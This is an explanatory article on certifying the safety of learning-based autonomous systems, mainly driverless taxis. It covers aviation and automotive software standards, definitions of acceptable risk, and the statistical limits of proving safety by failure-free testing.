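# Certifying the Safety of Learning-Based Autonomous Systems under Uncertainty

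## Learned components and what certification asks of them

A learning-based autonomous system is a machine that acts in the physical world without continuous human control and has at least one safety-relevant part trained on data. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others include aircraft that find the runway with a camera and a neural network, and some robots and medical devices. Before such a machine goes into service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. Certification is the formal version of that decision, in which a regulator, or a body it has authorised, judges that the evidence for the system's safety is sufficient.

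The established ways of reaching that judgement developed around software that people write line by line. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe the difference between such software and machine learning as one between deduction and induction. A programmer writes the rules that a conventional program follows. Engineers choose the general structure of a neural network, but nobody writes the rule it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

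### A taxi and a pedestrian

A driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the taxi can brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, its braking distance is v²/2a, or about 14 metres. It travels another 7 metres in the half second its computer takes to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes. To stop in time, the taxi's neural network therefore has to detect the pedestrian at least 21 metres away, or 31 metres on a wet road, where the brakes might manage only 4 m/s².

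An autonomous vehicle processes sensor data in four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser that measures distance) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

The trained share of this chain has changed over the years. Developers once used a separate model for each small job, such as one for pedestrians, one for cars and one for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that arrangement unmaintainable at scale, and the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has moved to fewer and larger models. Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three trained components.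 One fuses the sensor data and outputs objects. A slower one, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third, a decoder, takes in the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Perception, prediction and planning therefore all contain learned parts. The taxi in this example follows the same pattern and uses hand-written code for control.

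Waymo's cars also have a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it raises some of the same questions as the planner it checks.

Some developers go further and train one "end-to-end" network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial reason to say so. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had already pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that an end-to-end network has no separate units for an assessor to examine. Any internal division of labour emerges during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it arbitrarily.

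### The conventional route

The main reference for aircraft software is DO-178C, which both the American and European aviation regulators accept. The main reference for car electronics is ISO 26262. The sequence of work is much the same under both standards, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes it for DO-178C's predecessor.

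A safety assessment first determines how bad a failure of the software would be and assigns the software a level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers then write requirements, each precise enough to test. For the taxi, one might read: "If an object is in the vehicle's path and less than two seconds from collision, command full braking." They refine the requirements into a detailed design, which programmers turn into code.

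Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because tests derived from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does and would never reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that developers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. Tracing in both directions exposes requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

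The last step measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, every statement must run at least once. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which means the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the taxi brakes if the radar reports an obstacle *or* the camera reports a pedestrian. A test with only the radar condition true and another with both conditions false make the decision come out both ways, but a program that accidentally left out the camera condition would pass both. A third test, with only the camera condition true, would expose the mistake.

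For a decision with *n* inputs, this takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the minimum is 37 tests, and running all 2³⁶ combinations at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not carry over to software, so coverage serves as a substitute. If tests show that the program does everything the requirements call for, and coverage shows that those tests exercised all the code, there is little room for unintended behaviour.

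### Where a trained network breaks each step

The difficulty of certifying learned components starts with the requirements, although much can still be specified. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a research system, tested only in simulation, that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for one that isn't there, and set numerical limits. When an object is less than four seconds from collision by the radar's estimate, the network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. False detections per image must not exceed 0.1%, and the network must process at least ten images a second.

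They also required that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This requirement matters because there is no reason to expect misses to be independent. Poor light or an unusual coat that causes a miss in one image is still there a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce five misses in a row only about once in 600,000 sequences.

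These numbers specify how often the network must be right, but they don't define a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and suspect that there cannot be a complete one. A partial rule, such as that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, can eliminate some false alarms, but the rest of the requirement is implicit in the training examples. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, therefore treat data as "instances of the requirements". Anything missing from the data is then also missing from the requirement, and someone reading the written document would not notice. The SMIRK developers required their network to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but their simulator supplied only eight human figures, in which the only child was a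 boy and the only construction worker was a man.

Design and code come next, and here the link from requirement to implementation gives way. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive, mostly multiplication and addition. What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can trace a weight to a requirement:

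- There are often millions of weights, and different subsets come into play for different inputs, so the effect of any single one on the output is impossible to follow.
- The values come from examples and have no basis in physics or in a written requirement. To trace a weight, an engineer would have to trace the data.
- The intermediate layers of some networks build up representations that people cannot interpret.

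Retraining can also change a learned component's weights. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result even on the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment for a new version.

Engineers can still test a learned component, but a pass is weaker evidence than it is for hand-written code. A tester who has seen the hand-written braking rule work at 1.9 seconds from collision can read the code and be fairly sure it will work at 1.8. Durand and colleagues list local instability, in which a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, as a major failure mode of learned models. A thousand correct detections therefore support an estimate of the error rate on similar images, but give little certainty about the next one. A European aviation report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) states that "the link between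 requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* misreads that sentence to mean that a network may give different outputs for the same input. This is true of systems that sample their outputs randomly, as chatbots usually do, but a pedestrian detector with fixed weights and no sampling always gives the same answer to the same image. Statistics are needed because nobody can derive the detector's answer to a new image from the requirements.

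*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) scored the methods that ISO 26262 recommends and found that, without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. It made the generous assumption that people could interpret the software.

Coverage fails most completely. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network. The arithmetic shows why. A typical artificial neuron computes

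y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the *x*'s are its inputs, the *w*'s its weights and *b* a constant that training also sets. Every image goes through the same sums. Even if a programmer writes the "max" as an if-statement, thousands of neurons share that statement, and one image will normally send it both ways. A photograph of an empty street could thus earn the taxi's detector full marks at level A, without the network ever having received a picture of a pedestrian. And coverage was the step meant to reveal unintended behaviour.

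Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. Since then, Bezzecchi and colleagues have described how the American aviation regulator and Collins Aerospace agreed on a method for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the regulator chose this case because the pilot makes the decision, so little could go wrong. A driverless taxi is a much harder case because it has no driver to make the decisions.

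### Terms for the assessor's decision

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification allows the taxi's detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians and it misses 6% in a properly conducted test, it passes verification on that point. Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification is also safe and fit for real use. Here, that includes checking whether 7% was a sensible limit and whether a taxi with such a detector actually stops for people. Training makes the distinction between verification and validation less clear. If the data define part of the requirement, the data must be validated too. Agogino and colleagues list properties to check, including accuracy, completeness and how well the data represent the conditions of use.

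Tambon and colleagues use a definition of certification in which a third party gives written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. Type approval, which European countries use for cars, fits this definition well because an authority approves the design before anyone may sell the product. The United States uses self-certification, which does not strictly fit, since the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the authority may check afterwards. An official would examine the taxi's pedestrian detector before the first ride under type approval, but quite possibly only after a crash under self-certification.

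Whichever route applies, the decision covers only the system's operational design domain, which is the stated set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to operate. For the taxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow. The SMIRK developers made theirs as narrow as they could, limiting it to a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A narrow domain makes the evidence easier to collect but the approved system less useful.

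Inside the domain, an assessor meets two kinds of uncertainty. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) survey how engineers handle both in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data does not remove it. However many parked vans the taxi has passed, it remains uncertain whether a child will run out from behind the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data or analysis can reduce it. For example, developers may not have tested how well the detector recognises a wheelchair user under an umbrella. Khan and colleagues point out that weather can involve both kinds. Whether it rains tomorrow is a matter of chance, but engineers could measure the taxi's stopping distance on a particular wet street. Engineers can allow for aleatory uncertainty by having the taxi slow down beside parked vans, and can reduce epistemic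 uncertainty by testing the detector on more people with umbrellas.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it operates. Suppose the taxi's training images date from April to September, and it then works through a northern winter of low sun, early dusk and people in long dark coats. The miss rate measured on summer images may no longer hold. Agogino and colleagues count every input within the operational design domain as free of shift by definition, because developers are supposed to sample their data from the whole domain. That is a strong assumption. The taxi's domain includes rain at night, and if only a handful of training images show those conditions, the taxi can encounter a shift without leaving its domain.

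An assessor can ask to see results from road tests and from statistical tests of the network, mathematical proofs that its output stays within bounds, and run-time monitors that step in when it does not. Other evidence includes simulations of scenarios too rare or dangerous to stage, crash records from vehicles already in service, and findings from incident investigations. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality, so developers combine them, usually in a structured argument called a safety case. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria, which are stated levels of risk or comparisons that a system must meet before release. The company applies them before any major change to its cars or the territory they cover. There is not yet a settled way to combine the different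 kinds of evidence, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

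## Definitions of safety and targets for acceptable risk

Someone has to decide what the evidence for a driverless taxi's safety should show before an assessor can judge whether it is sufficient. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, concludes that there is no single concise definition of safety. Engineers and regulators mostly use four definitions, and the same taxi can meet one but not another. A system may count as safe if it never leaves a set of safe states, if it fails less often than a stated rate, if it does no worse than a human, or if it poses no unreasonable risk.

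### Staying within a set of safe states

Control engineers have traditionally framed safety as "forward invariance", which means that a system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. Let x(t) be the system's state at time t, such as its position and speed, and let S be the set of states that count as safe. S is forward invariant if

x(0) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

and this has to hold for every disturbance the designers allow for, such as a wet road.

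For the taxi, let the state be its distance d from a stationary obstacle and its speed v. The obvious safe set, d > 0, is not forward invariant. A taxi 5 metres from a wall at 50 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no command from its computer can now prevent a crash. The designers have to shrink the set to the states from which the taxi can still stop:

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/2a}

where v²/2a is the braking distance, as before. If the taxi brakes fully on reaching the edge of this set, d and v²/2a both shrink at v metres per second, so d never falls below v²/2a. Adding the half-second detection delay moves the edge out to the 21 metres calculated earlier for 50 km/h.

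Forward invariance permits no failures, and engineers can sometimes prove it mathematically, but the proof holds only if its assumptions do. In this example, it assumes a stationary obstacle at a known position. If a child might run out 5 metres ahead at any moment, the taxi is guaranteed to stop in time only if it drives at 20 km/h or less. A company that wants to pass parked vans faster than that has to assume that no child will run out, and forward invariance cannot express how likely that assumption is to fail.

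### A failure rate below a number

A rate-based definition of safety allows some failures but limits how often they can occur. If λ is the expected number of failures per hour, the system is safe when λ ≤ λₘₐₓ, where λₘₐₓ is the maximum acceptable rate. Aviation has long used a version of this definition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures by severity and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour.

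| Severity | Typical effect | Must be no more than | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ |

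The last row is the one-in-a-billion target. It goes back to the certification of Concorde, for which British officials in the 1960s started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which gave all the systems together a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

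10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target thus rests on a historical rate, a rough estimate and an assumed round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft in service have been acceptably safe, and states that the figures are not accident-rate goals. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator also plans to apply the target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

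The FAA requires more than meeting a numerical target. With very few exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, so a catastrophe normally takes at least two failures, and the calculation often assumes that these are independent. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit of once in a billion. But if one failure in a thousand disables both computers, the rate rises to once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, including errors in specification and design. For two neural networks, training on the same images would be an obvious possible common cause.

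Road safety statistics use miles, so comparing them with aviation's target takes a conversion. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the American road safety regulator, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), drivers reported covering 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes on an average day, which is 30.9 miles per hour. The rate per hour is therefore

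1.02 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30.9 miles per hour ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or one death in about 3.2 million hours of driving. The rate for the whole of 2025 was slightly higher, at 1.10 per 100 million miles in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), which works out at 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The 2026 figure is about 300 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but this ratio exaggerates the relative danger of driving because the aviation limit applies to one failure condition, while the road figure covers deaths from every cause, including drunk drivers and burst tyres. The limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, 10⁻⁷, is about a third of the road rate. The rate that British officials assumed for severe air accidents from all causes, 10⁻⁶, is three times the road rate, although one such accident can kill hundreds of people.

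The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. A city taxi that averages 15 miles per hour, half the speed of the average American vehicle, has half that vehicle's death rate per hour if their death rates per mile are equal.

### No worse than a human driver

The comparative definition replaces the fixed number with a person: the system is safe if its risk is no higher than that of a reference driver. A closely related idea is "positive risk balance", which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set as a condition for licensing in 2017. It requires automated driving to do less harm overall than human driving. In symbols,

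Σ fₖ(human) × sₖ > Σ fₖ(system) × sₖ

where fₖ is how often each kind of harm occurs per mile and sₖ is how severe it is. Somebody has to choose the severities, for example by deciding how many broken legs weigh as much as one death.

A safety target based on human driving must also specify which drivers to use as the benchmark. Suppose, in an invented example, that the drivers of one city cover 100 million miles and cause 100 serious crashes, or one per million miles. Drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers account for 10 million of those miles and 40 of the crashes. Excluding them lowers the benchmark to about 0.67 crashes per million miles. Sober, attentive drivers who speed, follow too closely or misjudge the conditions account for another 20 million miles and 25 crashes. Excluding them as well lowers it to 0.5, half the rate for all drivers.

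| Reference driver | Miles | Serious crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver (everyone) | 100 million | 100 | 1.00 |
| Attentive, unimpaired driver | 90 million | 60 | 0.67 |
| Competent and careful driver | 70 million | 35 | 0.50 |

A taxi fleet with 0.8 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 20% lower than the average driver's, 20% higher than an attentive driver's and 60% higher than a competent and careful driver's.

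The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. UN News (2026) reports that a United Nations regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. Neither standard specifies a crash rate. People consulted by the British government described such a driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority's benchmark is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the UN regulation, under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept and no approach would count as better than another, so two companies could meet the same standard while requiring quite different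 levels of performance.

The British government expects automated vehicles that behave like competent and careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This inference is reasonable for people. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume that they will also recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but cannot assume this of a trained network. Even the average driver in the invented city has only one serious crash in a million miles, so an examiner can observe how a vehicle behaves during a test drive but learn almost nothing about its crash rate.

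### Absence of unreasonable risk

A driverless taxi can crash because a component fails, or because its detector works as designed but is not good enough at dusk. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the second problem, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies", whether these lie in the intended function or in its implementation. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral values.

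This definition can account for factors that a single rate omits, such as who bears the risk and whether anyone could have prevented it, but it sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting numerical criteria for how many undiscovered weaknesses may remain when a vehicle goes into service.

An acceptance criterion has to specify what the standard leaves open. To be testable, it must state the harm, the unit of exposure, the conditions and the required confidence. For the taxi, it might require 95% confidence that there will be fewer than 0.5 serious crashes per million miles on the city's mapped streets. A company may need several criteria, since a limit on serious crashes alone would permit any number of minor ones.

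British safety law, mainly for workplaces and industrial sites, has a more definite test. Those responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. A safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost, in money, time and trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes:

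measure required unless cost > k × benefit, with k greater than 1

Suppose an extra radar costs £500 per car in a fleet of 1,000 taxis, or £500,000 in total, and is expected to prevent 0.1 deaths over the fleet's life. If the assessor values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000 and the cost is two and a half times as much. The law sets no fixed value for k, so whether that is grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement. At £100 per car, the radar would clearly be required.

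A fleet can pass the comparison with human drivers and fail ALARP, or the reverse. One that crashes half as often as competent and careful drivers still fails ALARP if its operator leaves out the £100 radar. ALARP could also be met by a fleet that crashes more often than those drivers, if every remaining improvement were ruinously expensive. For this reason, British regulators also set upper limits on risk that apply whatever the cost.

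### Three hard cases

An automated fleet can reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to pedestrians. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and an automated fleet that replaced them would kill 15 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, so the fleet would have a positive risk balance and meet any limit on total deaths that human drivers meet. But the risk to pedestrians, who don't get the benefit of riding in the vehicles, would rise by 75%.

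Averages can hide such shifts even without automation. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that American cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025 even as total road deaths approached a record low. RoSPA, an accident-prevention charity, warned the British government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. The government's draft principles would rule out "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The pedestrians' 75% surely counts as disproportionate, but the wording could allow smaller increases. A stricter criterion would require that no group's risk rise at all, but checking it would take more data because each group suffers fewer crashes than the whole population.

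Suppose a fleet crashes half as often as competent and careful drivers, but occasionally drives at full speed into an overturned lorry because its training images showed only upright lorries. The fleet meets a competent-and-careful-driver standard based on crash rates, but fails one based on behaviour, since any competent driver would brake. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on what the company knows. Before the first such crash, the weakness may be one of the unknowns that any complex system contains. Afterwards, continuing to operate the fleet without a fix or a restriction would be hard to call reasonable. Similarly, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient for aircraft if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

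A bizarre error suggests that the system has learned something wrong, and nobody yet knows where else that will matter. Such errors are therefore a reason to be less confident about the fleet's future safety. They don't make the harm already counted any worse, because a victim is no worse off for having died in a strange way, and people also make errors no machine would, such as falling asleep.

*Science of Safe AI* observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet whose vehicles all choose unsafe actions because of the same problem. Suppose 10,000 human drivers together cause one death a year. An automated fleet of the same size usually causes none, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty software update kills 50 people before the company can withdraw it. The expected toll is 0.5 deaths a year, half the human figure. A limit on the average rate would not distinguish this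 fleet from one that killed one person every other year.

Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic comes closest to addressing faults shared across a fleet, but it applies to the systems of one aircraft and would have to be extended to the whole fleet. A proof of forward invariance would cover every vehicle, but a mistaken assumption in the proof would also affect them all.

### Whether a better average is enough for release

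The main argument for releasing a system once it is safer than the average driver is that waiting leads to avoidable deaths. If vehicles 20% safer than average took over a tenth of American driving, and replaced a typical mix of drivers, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year, based on the 36,640 estimated for 2025. The British government uses a version of this argument against setting the bar higher than a competent and careful driver. It expects a higher bar to delay deployment and its safety benefits, and industry respondents told it that nobody has defined a measurable standard at that level. One respondent added that overcautious automated cars could provoke other drivers to drive aggressively.

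One criticism of the average-driver benchmark is that a fleet can meet it and still raise the risk for careful drivers. In the invented city, a fleet with 0.8 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver, but a sober, attentive person who takes this taxi instead of driving raises their crash risk from 0.67 to 0.8. Someone who would otherwise have driven drunk or distracted cuts theirs from 4 to 0.8. The fleet therefore reduces crashes only if drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers would have driven more than 4% of the miles it replaces. A late-night service outside bars would easily exceed that share, but one that mainly replaced professional taxi drivers might not.

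Public opinion is another reason to set a higher standard. When an earlier British government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and several wanted a more ambitious one. Research cited in the 2026 consultation found that safety above that level could significantly increase public support. Releasing the technology to save lives sooner could delay its benefits if a strange or preventable death turned people against it.

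A better average safety record is a strong reason to let a fleet operate, provided the comparison is with the drivers it actually replaces. It does not excuse leaving a known fault unfixed when the fix is cheap, or moving the danger onto pedestrians. British law already goes beyond a simple average by giving its safety principles two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as competent and careful drivers, and roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

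The British government's draft sets no numerical target for either aim. The government argues that accident rates vary between types of road, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that crash statistics arrive too late for a decision about release. In the short to medium term, it also expects British trials to be too small to show with statistical confidence whether a fleet has met such a target.

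## How much failure-free testing can show

The simplest evidence that a driverless taxi is safe is a long record of driving without a serious failure. The length required depends on the safety target, and showing that the taxi meets a target for deaths would take a far longer record than any British trial is likely to provide.

### The zero-failure calculation

Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile. Suppose that p never changes and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean miles that a vehicle with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

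(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that a car's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing the same for more common harms takes much less driving, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Showing that the taxi in the earlier example meets its limit of 0.5 serious crashes per million miles takes 6 million miles without one.

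The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than the benchmark would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

The test also fails many good fleets. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A tester can allow for some deaths by driving further. These figures follow from the general formula given by Kalra and Paddock.

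| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same claim | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 |
| 3 | 711 million | 32 |

The tester must choose the row before testing starts. If a company plans for no deaths but would extend the test to 435 million miles after one, a fleet no safer than the benchmark has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the two points.

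Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more miles. If its true death rate is 20% lower, 5 billion miles give an even chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. The test has to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09, and a difference that small can't be reliably separated from random variation until dozens of people have died. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

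Even these figures are calculated as if the human rate were known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish safety before release. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but it drove most of them in service, while its software was changing.

### One failure in ten billion hours

Aviation's targets are harder still to demonstrate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and the NASA researchers doubted that anyone could afford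 more than ten copies. The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is ten times looser, but showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would still take 3 billion failure-free hours.

Engineers have tried to avoid these waits by extrapolating. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the bug and start again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the results and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that rate, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would reach the target after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one.

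Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 528 occasions on which a human took over from Waymo's software. The models usefully predicted how far the cars would drive before the next takeover, typically 7,000 to 8,000 miles by the end of the data. Even for a modest safety target, though, the prediction has to hold for the software after its latest change. If that change made the software much worse, the curve would stay the same until the next failure.

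### Why redundant versions and sensors don't multiply

Redundancy might also reduce the testing needed. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, a voter takes the majority answer, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours, yet testers could check each version's failure rate in five weeks.

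The calculation is worthless without independence. Butler and Finelli show that the same three versions could then produce a system whose probability of failure in an hour is anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but software faults come from human reasoning, and different people can make the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

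No practical experiment can show that versions are independent enough. Suppose two versions each fail as rarely as the flight computers described earlier, but fail together once in ten million hours rather than once in ten billion, as independence implies. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

The same applies to sensors. A developer might test the taxi's cameras separately from its radar and lidar, show that each channel misses a hazard at most once in 10,000 hours, and multiply the two rates to get at most one joint miss in 100 million hours. Each test would take only 30,000 clean hours. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both channels, such as heavy spray, they fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests. Confirming the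 rate of once in 100 million directly would take 300 million clean hours with both channels running together.

Adding a safety monitor doesn't remove the problem either. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it watches. A monitor that catches most of one planner's errors may miss most of another's, so a company cannot measure the monitor's miss rate with one planner and multiply it by the error rate of another.

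Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at their target rate is 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second. For one that acts hourly it is 32 years, for one that acts daily 1.3 years, and for one that acts monthly 16 days. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might benefit. The exception does not cover the taxi's detector, which processes at least ten images a second. Testing it faster than real time means simulating the streets, and the result is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

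### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider survey of evidence. They found that testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and the argument that good engineering practice produces good software each reach a limit as the target gets stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but it often remains several powers of ten short of the requirement. Society can then deploy the system with limited confidence, do without it, or set a looser target. They wanted anyone who chose a looser target to present it as a political decision about acceptable risk rather than stretch the technical evidence.

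They objected that aviation demanded a tiny failure probability and, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepted evidence of careful development instead. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators still do this for design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets.

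In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and stood by its basic message. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the program that checks whether each answer is right. They also clarified that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible, though others had often cited them as doing so. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

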